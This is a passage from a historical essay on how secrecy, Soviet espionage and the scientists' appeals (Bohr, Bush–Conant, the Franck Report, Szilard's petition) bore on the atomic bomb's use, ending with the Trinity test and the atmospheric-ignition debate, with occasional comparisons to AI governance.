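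Germany had a similar problem. Army Ordnance distributed its scientists' reports on a "need-to-know" basis, and Walther Bothe apparently never learned directly that Wilhelm Hanle had found boron in his graphite. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have reached almost the same figure for carbon as the Americans did.

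Restricting information sometimes helped. Bush and Conant got a useful second opinion in 1941 because they kept the MAUD report from the National Academy's reviewers. Excluding the Navy, however, contributed to the delay in adopting Abelson's thermal diffusion.

In Chicago, Szilard (1942) complained more broadly about control from above. He wrote that directives might reasonably govern 90 percent of the work, but that the scientists would lack the evidence for sound decisions unless they could decide the rest themselves.

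### Soviet espionage

Compartmentalisation did not stop Soviet spies. The table lists the main deliveries by subject, with Ord's dates.

| Date | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | Several | Existence of American, British and German work on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | Natural-uranium reactors and the use of plutonium |
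| Spring 1943 | An unidentified physicist known as "Perseus" | Summaries of 237 American research papers |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos | Implosion and plutonium |
| February 1945 | Probably Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | American and British control of uranium supplies |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Components of the implosion bomb |
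| October 1945 | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos | The implosion bomb in detail |

Ord also says that Moscow learned in March 1945 that implosion could be useful, five months after the date he gives for Hall's report. The information may have taken that long to reach Soviet scientists.

By 1944 Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, had reviewed about 3,000 pages of recent intelligence material. The Soviets rarely offered the physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States was openly sending it industrial information, weapons and supplies under Lend-Lease. Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out through the same airfield as the official supplies. American security officers followed Oppenheimer but did not discover that Fuchs was spying for the Soviets.

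Open discussion at Los Alamos gave Fuchs and Hall a wide view of the project. But Greenglass, a machinist, passed on important details from his own narrow job, so stricter compartmentalization would not have stopped every leak. The laboratory redesigned the plutonium bomb in a year, which scientists forbidden to talk to one another probably could not have done.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than August 1945. But they could not make full use of those 29 months. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and in September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, for more help. Uranium was also scarce, and Kurchatov said that ore captured in Germany brought forward the first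 plutonium reactor by about a year.

Soviet physicists could also have made many of the discoveries themselves. Time's *Science* reported a Rand study that found their published work in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's. An estimate of one year is therefore easier to defend than one of two years. Ord infers from the leaks that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would keep its key ideas from rivals for only two months to two years.

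### Who took part in the decisions

Secrecy also limited who could discuss what the bomb was for. In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted policy to himself, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that Bush particularly wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton when he told the scientists to leave policy alone.

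Ord thinks the government should have asked the scientists for written advice, while making clear that the advice was not binding. The six policymakers had a war to run and spent little time on the bomb's long-term consequences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports a similar argument by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside governments and the trust that cooperation requires.

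Congress knew almost nothing about the project, which was funded through general military budgets. Stimson first briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State in 1943, but he dropped the inquiry when Stimson asked him to.

Truman became Vice-President in January 1945. His office had a place in Roosevelt's original policy group, but nobody briefed him on the project. Stimson mentioned a new explosive of enormous power to him on 12 April, the evening he became President, and Stimson and Groves gave him a full account on 25 April. By then, 103 days before Hiroshima, the plants were running and a bomber unit was training for the mission.

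This ignorance probably helped the building programme. The cost rose to almost four times Bush's figure of December 1942, and Groves never had to defend the increase at a public hearing. A well-informed Congress might have demanded savings or cancelled one of the uranium plants in 1943, when none of them was working properly. But secrecy also excluded people who might have asked in 1944 whether the bomb was still necessary.

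### The Smyth Report

Groves knew that the scientists would go home after the war and talk, so he had Henry Smyth write a public history. The government released it on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium in general terms but left out implosion. It also marked the limits of what the scientists could say, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains, and anyone who went further risked prosecution.

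Physicists in Pennsylvania soon worked out for themselves some of what Smyth had omitted from his report. They used the report as a starting point for seminars, and by early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book manuscript.

The report would have helped most countries a lot. The Soviets already had much of the information from spies, so they used it mainly to check that the spies were reliable. But they did learn something from a sentence in the first version about the problem that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. Censors removed it from the second version, and Soviet readers, comparing the two line by line, realized it must be important. Ord also points out that Bohr's proposal to inform Moscow before using the bomb would have done little harm, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology.

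### The secret that Hiroshima gave away

Ord considers the mere fact that a bomb could be built to be one of the most important secrets. Before August 1945, any government that started a programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Suppose a bomb is worth 200 to a government, a programme costs 100, and its advisers put the chance of success at 30 percent. The expected benefit is 60, less than the cost, so the government should refuse. Once it knows that a bomb works, the benefit rises to 200 for the same cost, even though nobody has told its scientists how to build one.

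Doubts of this kind held back the Soviet Union. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the government to start a military programme, but leading scientists in Moscow strongly opposed the idea. Flerov wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true. German Army Ordnance gave up the same year, partly because of similar doubts.

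Stalin had known about the American project for years, but Hiroshima proved that it had worked, and he then gave his own project far more resources and urgency. Heisenberg is an even clearer example, because he had no spies to help him. He corrected his calculation of the critical mass within eight days of Hiroshima, with little more to go on than news reports that the bomb had worked.

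## The scientists' proposals on control and use, 1944–1945

From early 1944 several scientists told British and American leaders that the secret of the bomb could not last and urged them to plan for its control before using it. Some wanted talks with Moscow, some a demonstration, and some a public offer of terms to Japan. None of these proposals changed how the United States used the bomb, although several of the officials who rejected them shared the scientists' view of the long-term danger.

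### Bohr's proposal to tell Moscow

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British team as a consultant, regularly visiting Los Alamos. The physicists there did not need his help, and he gave much of his attention to what would happen after the war. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb within a few years. He believed that rival countries could avoid an arms race only by opening their laboratories and factories to one another, and that no government would do that for a power it distrusted.

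Bohr therefore cared most about when Stalin heard about the bomb project. If Roosevelt and Churchill told him while the three countries were still allies, and before they had a bomb to threaten him with, he might take the news as an invitation to discuss control, but he would take it as a threat if they told him after using a bomb. Bohr did not propose giving Moscow any technical details.

Bohr had unusually good access. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's, raised the matter with the President early in 1944 and came away believing that Roosevelt wanted to hear British ideas on safeguards. Bohr carried that message to London. There, the Soviet embassy gave him a letter from the physicist Peter Kapitza, inviting him to settle in Moscow. Bohr cleared his friendly refusal with British intelligence, but the correspondence later counted against him.

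Churchill met Bohr on 16 May 1944, with Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann) present. Churchill and Cherwell spent much of the half-hour arguing with each other, and Bohr, who spoke softly and at length, never got his main point across. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive a letter, but not about politics. Roosevelt, who met Bohr on 26 August, was much friendlier. He talked with Bohr for more than an hour, seemed to agree that somebody should approach Moscow, and said he would raise the matter with Churchill.

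The two leaders met the next month at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In their memorandum, they considered using the bomb against Japan and rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to an international agreement. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least warned. Cherwell and others vouched for him, and the matter went no further.

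Roosevelt may have changed his mind at Hyde Park, or he may never have agreed with Bohr, since he often let visitors leave thinking he agreed with them. Because of Soviet spying, Bohr's proposal would have revealed little, but it was also less likely to work. Stalin already knew that his allies were hiding a bomb programme from him, so an announcement in 1944 would have told him only that they had decided to be frank. It is hard to believe he would have given up his own programme in return.

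### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Vannevar Bush and James Conant made a similar case to Stimson on 30 September 1944, less than two weeks after Hyde Park. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports the view of the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg. They think Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the United States and Britain could keep a monopoly on the bomb after the war had alarmed Bush and Conant.

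Bush and Conant told Secretary of War Stimson that another country could catch up in three or four years, and that hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the first atomic ones, might follow. They wanted the government to publish the project's history, except for manufacturing and military details, as soon as it had demonstrated the first bomb. An international office would then manage a free exchange of scientific information, and its staff could inspect laboratories and military sites in every country. They suggested that the first demonstration might take place over enemy territory or in the United States, followed by a warning to Japan. They made this suggestion more than eight months before the Chicago scientists proposed a demonstration.

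Stimson did not act on the plan that autumn, but he adopted much of its reasoning. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reproduces the three-page memorandum that Stimson took to Truman on 25 April 1945. In it, Stimson said that the American monopoly could not last and that without control "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". He thought the United States had a moral responsibility for any disaster that followed from its invention, but he did not conclude that it should refrain from using the bomb.

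### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

In January 1944, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard urged Bush to speed up the work because he thought the public would not accept the sacrifices needed for peace unless it had seen atomic weapons used in the war. By March 1945 he was more worried about the consequences, and he wrote a long memorandum arguing that American cities were so vulnerable to atomic attack that the country had to seek international control. Einstein again gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could meet him.

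Szilard tried Truman instead and went to the White House on 25 May. Truman's appointments secretary sent him to James Byrnes, at home in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard travelled there with Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, a senior member of the Chicago laboratory, and met Byrnes on 28 May. Szilard's own recollection is the fullest account of the meeting. Besides remarking on what Congress would expect for its $2 billion, Byrnes said that showing the bomb's power might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Eastern Europe. He also said Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard thought the bomb would make Moscow build its own faster, and he doubted Groves's claim about uranium.

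Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum on, according to the Nuclear Museum. He later wrote that he had disliked Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy. Byrnes was one of the few people who could have changed the policy. Szilard did not know that Byrnes was Truman's personal representative on the new Interim Committee, which was due to discuss the bomb three days later.

On his way back, Szilard saw Oppenheimer in Washington. By Szilard's account, Oppenheimer suggested that the Russians would understand if the Americans told them about the bomb and then used it on Japan. Szilard answered that they would understand it only too well.

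### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 with Truman's approval. Its members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), Byrnes, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department and George Harrison, Stimson's assistant. A Scientific Panel of Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer advised it. The committee's official task, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, was to study wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, and did not include the question of whether to use the bomb.

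The question came up anyway on 31 May, partly over lunch, when members discussed a harmless demonstration. They thought the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and even a successful explosion might not persuade Japan's leaders to surrender. A demonstration would also use up one of very few bombs and lose the advantage of surprise.

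These were good objections to an announced demonstration over Japan, but weaker ones to a demonstration in the American desert, where the Army was already preparing to test a plutonium device in July. George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to the test. Byrnes objected that Stalin would then ask to join the partnership, and the committee agreed. It decided that the United States should stay ahead in research and production while trying to improve relations with Moscow.

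The members wanted the bomb to have the greatest psychological effect. They settled on a target that was an essential war factory with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, sees this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the target was neither wholly military nor wholly civilian. Two days earlier, in a private talk with John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, Marshall had suggested using the bomb first on a military target such as a naval base, and warning civilians before any attack on an industrial area.

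*The Interim Committee Report* lists executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide as present when the committee met again on 1 June. They discussed how long the Soviet Union would need to build comparable plants, and Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought one like Hanford would take at least four or five years. Later that day the committee adopted Byrnes's proposal as its final advice. It recommended that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without prior warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June. They agreed to tell Moscow nothing yet, and discussed asking for settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in return for any later partnership.

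Groves also complained on 31 May about scientists whose discretion and loyalty he doubted. The members agreed to do nothing about them until the bomb had been tested or used.

### The Franck Report

Stimson let the Panel's members tell their colleagues that the committee existed and wanted scientists' views. Compton believed that scientists should have a substantial part in the decision, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, and he briefed his staff in Chicago on 2 June. They set up their own committees in response because, according to OSTI, many of them thought that building the bomb gave them a right to help decide its use. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the committee on social and political questions. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard.

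Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) finished their report in about a week. Rabinowitch drafted the text, but he later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, disclaimed any authority on national policy and said the scientists were writing because they knew of a grave danger that other citizens had not heard about.

They began by rejecting three ways in which the United States might try to stay safe on its own:

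- Secrecy would work for a few years at most. British scientists knew nearly everything, French scientists could catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. After the war the project's own staff would scatter to universities and carry on with related research.
- Controlling the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was already mining radium, which occurs with uranium.
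- Building more and better bombs would not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them together, and fear of being outnumbered might tempt him to strike first.

Without international control, they thought, the only protection was to spread out the country's people and factories. They expected a bomb ten years later to contain perhaps 20 kilograms of material, of which 6 percent would split. That is 1.2 kilograms, which they put at 20,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy three square miles of a city. A country with ten tons of such material could destroy 500 square miles or more, so the United States would have to arrange itself so that no 500 square miles were worth attacking. They admitted that this would mean a radical change in American society. (They also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, roughly twice the true figure.)

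The scientists believed international agreement was possible because every country had reason to fear atomic war. The obstacle was mistrust, so how the United States first revealed the bomb was "of great, perhaps fateful importance". A country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing was already burning down its main cities. They compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that the public opposed using gas even to shorten the war.

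The scientists' best-known proposal was to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan. But they did not recommend the same course for all circumstances.

| Circumstances | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International control looks achievable | Demonstrate the bomb before using it in war | A surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needs |
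| Control looks unlikely, and the work will still have public support | Neither use nor demonstrate the bomb yet | Other countries will start later and with less certainty, while the United States extends its lead |
| Control looks unlikely, and support depends on a demonstration | Postponing it may be unwise | Leaks could start the race while American work is falling behind |

The Franck Report also allowed that, after a demonstration, the United States might use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular area.

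The argument for delay is the less familiar half of the report and in some ways the stronger one, because it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Proof that a bomb worked would make it much easier for rival scientists to win support, as happened in Moscow after Hiroshima. But a demonstration would have provided the same proof, so the argument also counts against demonstrating the bomb. Whether to demonstrate it or hide it therefore depended on the chances of an agreement, and Franck and his colleagues could offer officials little evidence about those.

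They argued that a treaty without inspection would be worthless, because no country could stake its existence on another's signature. They suggested two systems of control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate on a large scale, though this would also prevent nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. Producers might dilute the material with other isotopes, so that turning it back into bomb fuel would take two or three years.

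### How far the report got

Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), officials told Franck that Stimson was away, so he and Compton left the report at Stimson's office. Compton added a covering note that weakened its case by pointing out that Franck's committee had not mentioned the lives that might be lost if the war lasted longer, or the risk that without military use the world would not grasp what the bomb meant. Szilard had made the second point to Bush in 1944. Compton still advised Stimson to study the report.

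Stimson probably never read the report, but on 26 June Harrison sent him a summary of its main arguments. The committee heard nothing back. Rabinowitch compared their position to being behind a "soundproof wall", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Army censors later inked over parts of the surviving copies. They changed "million" to "thousand" in the statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and blotted out a sentence after the passage on the fear of Germany.

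### The Scientific Panel's reply

Harrison referred the question of a demonstration to the Scientific Panel, which met at Los Alamos. The panel's two-page answer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), is dated 16 June. The panel wrote that scientists' opinions ranged from favouring a purely technical demonstration to favouring whatever military use would best bring about surrender, and that its own views were closer to military use. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

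The Panel's first recommendation was that before using the bomb, the United States should tell Britain, Russia, France and China about its progress and ask how they could cooperate to improve international relations. Accounts of the Panel's reply often leave this out, though it was close to what Bohr had wanted. The Panel and Franck's committee disagreed about using the bomb on Japan and about whether its use would help or hurt the chances of peace, but both wanted to avoid taking Russia by surprise.

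The Panel was less united than the reply suggests. Compton later recalled that Lawrence was the last to give up hope of a demonstration, and told the Army that the four members had not agreed on how to use the bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that when they gave their advice they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan, including whether an invasion was really inevitable. The Panel gave a firm opinion on a military question but ended its reply by saying that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

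The Interim Committee considered the Panel's advice on 21 June and reaffirmed its own earlier advice. But it recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at their coming conference. Truman eventually mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, but did not call it atomic or propose any cooperation. The committee also wanted to cancel a clause in the Quebec agreement of 1943 (Burr dates it to 1944) that required British consent before the United States used the bomb.

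Bard then changed his mind. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, so that the United States would keep its reputation as a "great humanitarian nation". There is some evidence that he put this to Truman in person, but he later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the new director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels polled 150 of them on five options.

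| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
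| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim a majority, since 83 percent chose some kind of demonstration and 87 percent chose an option that allowed for military use. The interpretation of the result depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option meant by a "military demonstration in Japan". They may have meant an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base or the destruction of one city. If they meant the destruction of a city, Hiroshima itself was the demonstration, and "full use" referred to the attacks that would follow.

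Compton told the Army that the voters strongly favoured the second option and that he preferred it too. The Panel he sat on had endorsed direct military use, so he evidently saw little conflict between that and the second option. Many of the voters probably did see a conflict. They did not know the planned targets or how many bombs there would be, and Daniels did not ask what they meant.

### The petition

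Szilard had stopped expecting to change the decision. When the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was near. He decided that scientists should at least put their moral objections on record, and wrote the first version of a petition, dated 3 July. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that he had left out arguments from expediency because a short petition could not do them justice. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest would have put their lives at risk, while the project's scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

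The first version was blunt. In Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Some colleagues thought this went too far, and Szilard revised it. The final version, Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dates from 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. The signers conceded that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare" and that the country might in some circumstances have to resort to them. They made two requests:

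- Truman should not use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused.
- If that happened, he should decide the question himself, in the light of the moral responsibilities involved.

They also warned that a country which set the precedent might be responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version of the petition. By job title, there were about as many chemists as physicists, although Burr describes the signers as mainly physicists and biologists. At least twenty were research assistants or had "Junior" in their titles. Eugene Wigner was the most eminent signer apart from Szilard. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed. The Army later drew up lists that marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date the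 signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate.

Other scientists opposed the petition. Edward Teller wrote to Szilard that building the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide its use, and that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that they had to prevent another war. Oppenheimer did not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos, and Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting it. A counter-petition argued that soldiers risking their lives were entitled to the weapons designed for them. At Oak Ridge, more than sixty scientists took a middle position and asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it.

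Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but the Nuclear Museum and the dates on the covering letters indicate a different route. He seems to have confused the petition with the memorandum that Szilard took to Spartanburg.

| Date | The petition | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Szilard completes the final version | Truman is in Potsdam |
| 19 July | Szilard gives it to Compton in a sealed envelope | The Interim Committee discusses future research |
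| 24 July | Compton sends it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy | Stimson tells Truman when the bombs will be ready |
| 25 July | Nichols sends it to Groves | The Army issues the bombing order |
| 1 August | Groves sends it to Stimson's office | Truman is still in Europe |
| 6 August | It remains in the files | The United States bombs Hiroshima |

Groves kept the petition for a week. The Nuclear Museum says that Stimson was still in Europe when it reached his office, but he had returned to Washington in late July. Stimson's staff filed the petition, reasoning that the government had already settled the question and that the President was abroad, and Truman never saw it.

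### Why the appeals failed

Lateness explains the petition's failure better than it explains the failure of the other proposals. The petition reached Groves on the day of the bombing order, and there was no obvious moment at which Truman could have granted it. Groves said in a 1960s interview, which Wellerstein reproduces, that the President never issued a formal paper ordering the attack. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Bohr, Bush and Conant also failed, although they acted early enough. Bohr saw Churchill nearly fifteen months before Hiroshima, and Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson more than ten months before it.

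The Army's control of the channels made it harder for scientists to be heard. Groves had Szilard under surveillance, delayed his petition and had good reason to keep it from Truman. Fifteen project scientists who wanted a chemist on the Scientific Panel, and suggested Urey, also had to send their request upwards and hope it succeeded. But the best-connected scientists bypassed the Army. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill, Szilard met Byrnes, and Bush could write directly to Stimson, yet the officials who heard these arguments in person rejected them.

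A direct appeal might still have had some effect on Truman. Wellerstein argues that Truman wrongly believed the target would be purely military. If so, the most important thing to tell him was that the bomb would destroy a city. Szilard said this plainly in the first version of his petition, but he removed the passages about destroying Japanese cities to make the petition acceptable to more signers.

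Disagreement among the scientists made it easier for officials to proceed. Stimson could cite four eminent physicists against the seven on Franck's committee, and Compton could present an ambiguous poll as support. But the scientists would not necessarily have succeeded if they had agreed. Harrison noted on 26 June that many of them, whether or not they supported the Franck Report, wanted Stalin to hear about the bomb before the United States used it. The Panel and the Interim Committee wanted this too, but Truman made only a vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam.

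The scientists' ignorance of military plans weakened their arguments. They could not judge whether Japan was close to surrender, because they knew nothing of the intercepted Japanese telegrams or of the plan to invade Kyushu on 1 November. The Chicago petition's signers also did not know that officials were already arguing about the surrender terms. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State, wanted to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, but others feared that any concession would prolong the war. On 26 July the Allies published terms that promised Japanese soldiers peaceful lives at home, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have claimed that this roughly met the petition's first condition, though the terms mentioned neither the emperor nor the atomic bomb.

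Officials and scientists disagreed mainly about what using the bomb would achieve. Stimson, Bush and Conant accepted that the American monopoly would be short and that an arms race could be catastrophic. But they wanted to end the war quickly, and they thought that showing the bomb's power in battle might make other countries more willing to accept international control. Sherwin points out that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Russians. The committee thought the shock would ruin the chances of agreement, while some of the advisers hoped it would make Moscow more cooperative. Nobody had evidence to settle this in June 1945, and Truman was unlikely to give up a new weapon during a war because of a guess about how Stalin would react.

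### Control after the war

After the bombings the Scientific Panel moved closer to the views of Franck's committee. In August 1945 Compton, Lawrence and colleagues told Stimson in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* that the country's safety could not rest mainly on its weapons and depended on preventing future wars. Byrnes, by now Secretary of State, was doubtful. According to State Department minutes from that October, he agreed that cooperation would require free inspection at all times, but pointed out that American officials could not get reliable information even from Romania and Bulgaria. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no country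 could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. A demonstration instead of the bombing of Hiroshima might have reduced the mistrust, but it would not have settled which side had to make the first concession. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, roughly as Franck's committee had predicted.

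## From the Trinity test to Hiroshima and Nagasaki

While Szilard was collecting signatures in Chicago, scientists at Los Alamos were preparing to test the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. The test, which Oppenheimer named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman's conference with Stalin and Churchill opened at Potsdam. The United States bombed Hiroshima 21 days later.

### A date chosen for Potsdam

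The politicians and the scientists each adjusted their timetable to suit the other. According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman delayed the Potsdam conference until mid-July, hoping that the project would have shown by then that the bomb worked. Los Alamos had first planned to test on 4 July. In mid-June Oppenheimer moved the date to between 13 and 23 July, and on 30 June the division leaders reported that 16 July was the earliest they could be ready. Forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July, but the President needed the result as soon as possible, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, an official report that History Weblog (2022) reprints in part.

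Rain could drop radioactive dust on a small area, and which towns lay under the cloud would depend on the wind. Jack Hubbard, the test's meteorologist, had recommended 18 to 21 July, with 12 to 14 July as his second choice. He mentioned the 16th only as a possibility, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*.

The hurry affected the bomb too. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that the laboratory needed two sets of explosives, one for the bomb and one for a copy without plutonium that would be used to test the implosion two days earlier, but did not have enough good blocks for both. Many had air pockets, which could have made the implosion uneven. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, spent most of a night opening the pockets with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. The assembly crew sealed the bomb's case with Scotch tape because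 they had no time to apply a plastic coating. On 14 July the test of the copy seemed to show that the implosion would be too weak, and Hans Bethe had to rework the data before he could say that the bomb would probably succeed.

The Trinity test was rushed for diplomatic reasons. Delaying it by two or three days would have slowed the bomb-building programme very little. Use of the uranium bomb did not depend on the test, and most of that bomb left Los Alamos for the Pacific on 14 July.

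Hubbard had feared bad weather, and it was raining on the night of the test. Los Alamos had scheduled the test for 4 a.m. so that most people nearby would be asleep. Firing in the rain would have contaminated the surrounding area, but waiting a day would have left Truman without an answer when the talks began. Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the test to 5.30, although more people would be awake to see it. The rain stopped at 4, and at 4.45 Hubbard forecast conditions that were "possible but not ideal". Any one of the four men responsible for the final decision could have stopped the test, but none did.

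### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

While they waited, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, according to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*. The physicists had treated the same question seriously three years earlier. Groves was annoyed at first but later decided Fermi's joke had calmed people down.

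In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley was studying whether the heat of a fission bomb could make the nuclei in a charge of heavy hydrogen fuse and release energy. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also start fusion in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If each heated region released enough energy to heat the next, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton. In a recollection that Ord quotes, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of this.

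A fusion reaction can spread through a gas only if it heats the gas faster than radiation cools it. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, and gas that hot radiates its energy away very quickly. Teller had reached his alarming result by making very pessimistic assumptions, and further calculations soon convinced him and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. Carr credits Bethe with the demonstration and says that Emil Konopinski later confirmed it. In 1946, after the United States had exploded five bombs, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. They found that air would lose energy faster than it gained it, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than anyone expected.

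In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. This was the limit Compton remembered setting, though people often repeat it as the physicists' estimate of the risk. It is also hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a probability, because the physicists had worked out whether the energy gains could exceed the losses, and the remaining risk was that they had made a mistake.

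Official histories treat the matter as settled but word it differently. Carr, the laboratory's historian, writes that the physicists showed ignition "could not happen", while the Department of Energy's *Safety and the Trinity Test* says they dismissed it as "an unlikely possibility".

Ord is more critical, because secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculations and the scientists who made them wanted the bomb to go ahead. He compares the case with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected five megatons and got about three times that, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing when in fact it supplied much of the energy. They had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than Teller's group had in 1942. Ord would have liked one team to look for the strongest arguments against proceeding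 and another to analyse the problem separately.

At the temperatures a fission bomb could reach, the energy losses were so much larger than the gains that an error of a factor of three would probably not have changed the answer. But such a margin is reliable only if the calculation includes every reaction that matters, and the designers of Castle Bravo left an important one out of theirs. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the air, but Ord is still right that they should have had an outside check. It would have taken a few theorists a few weeks, and they had three years to do it.

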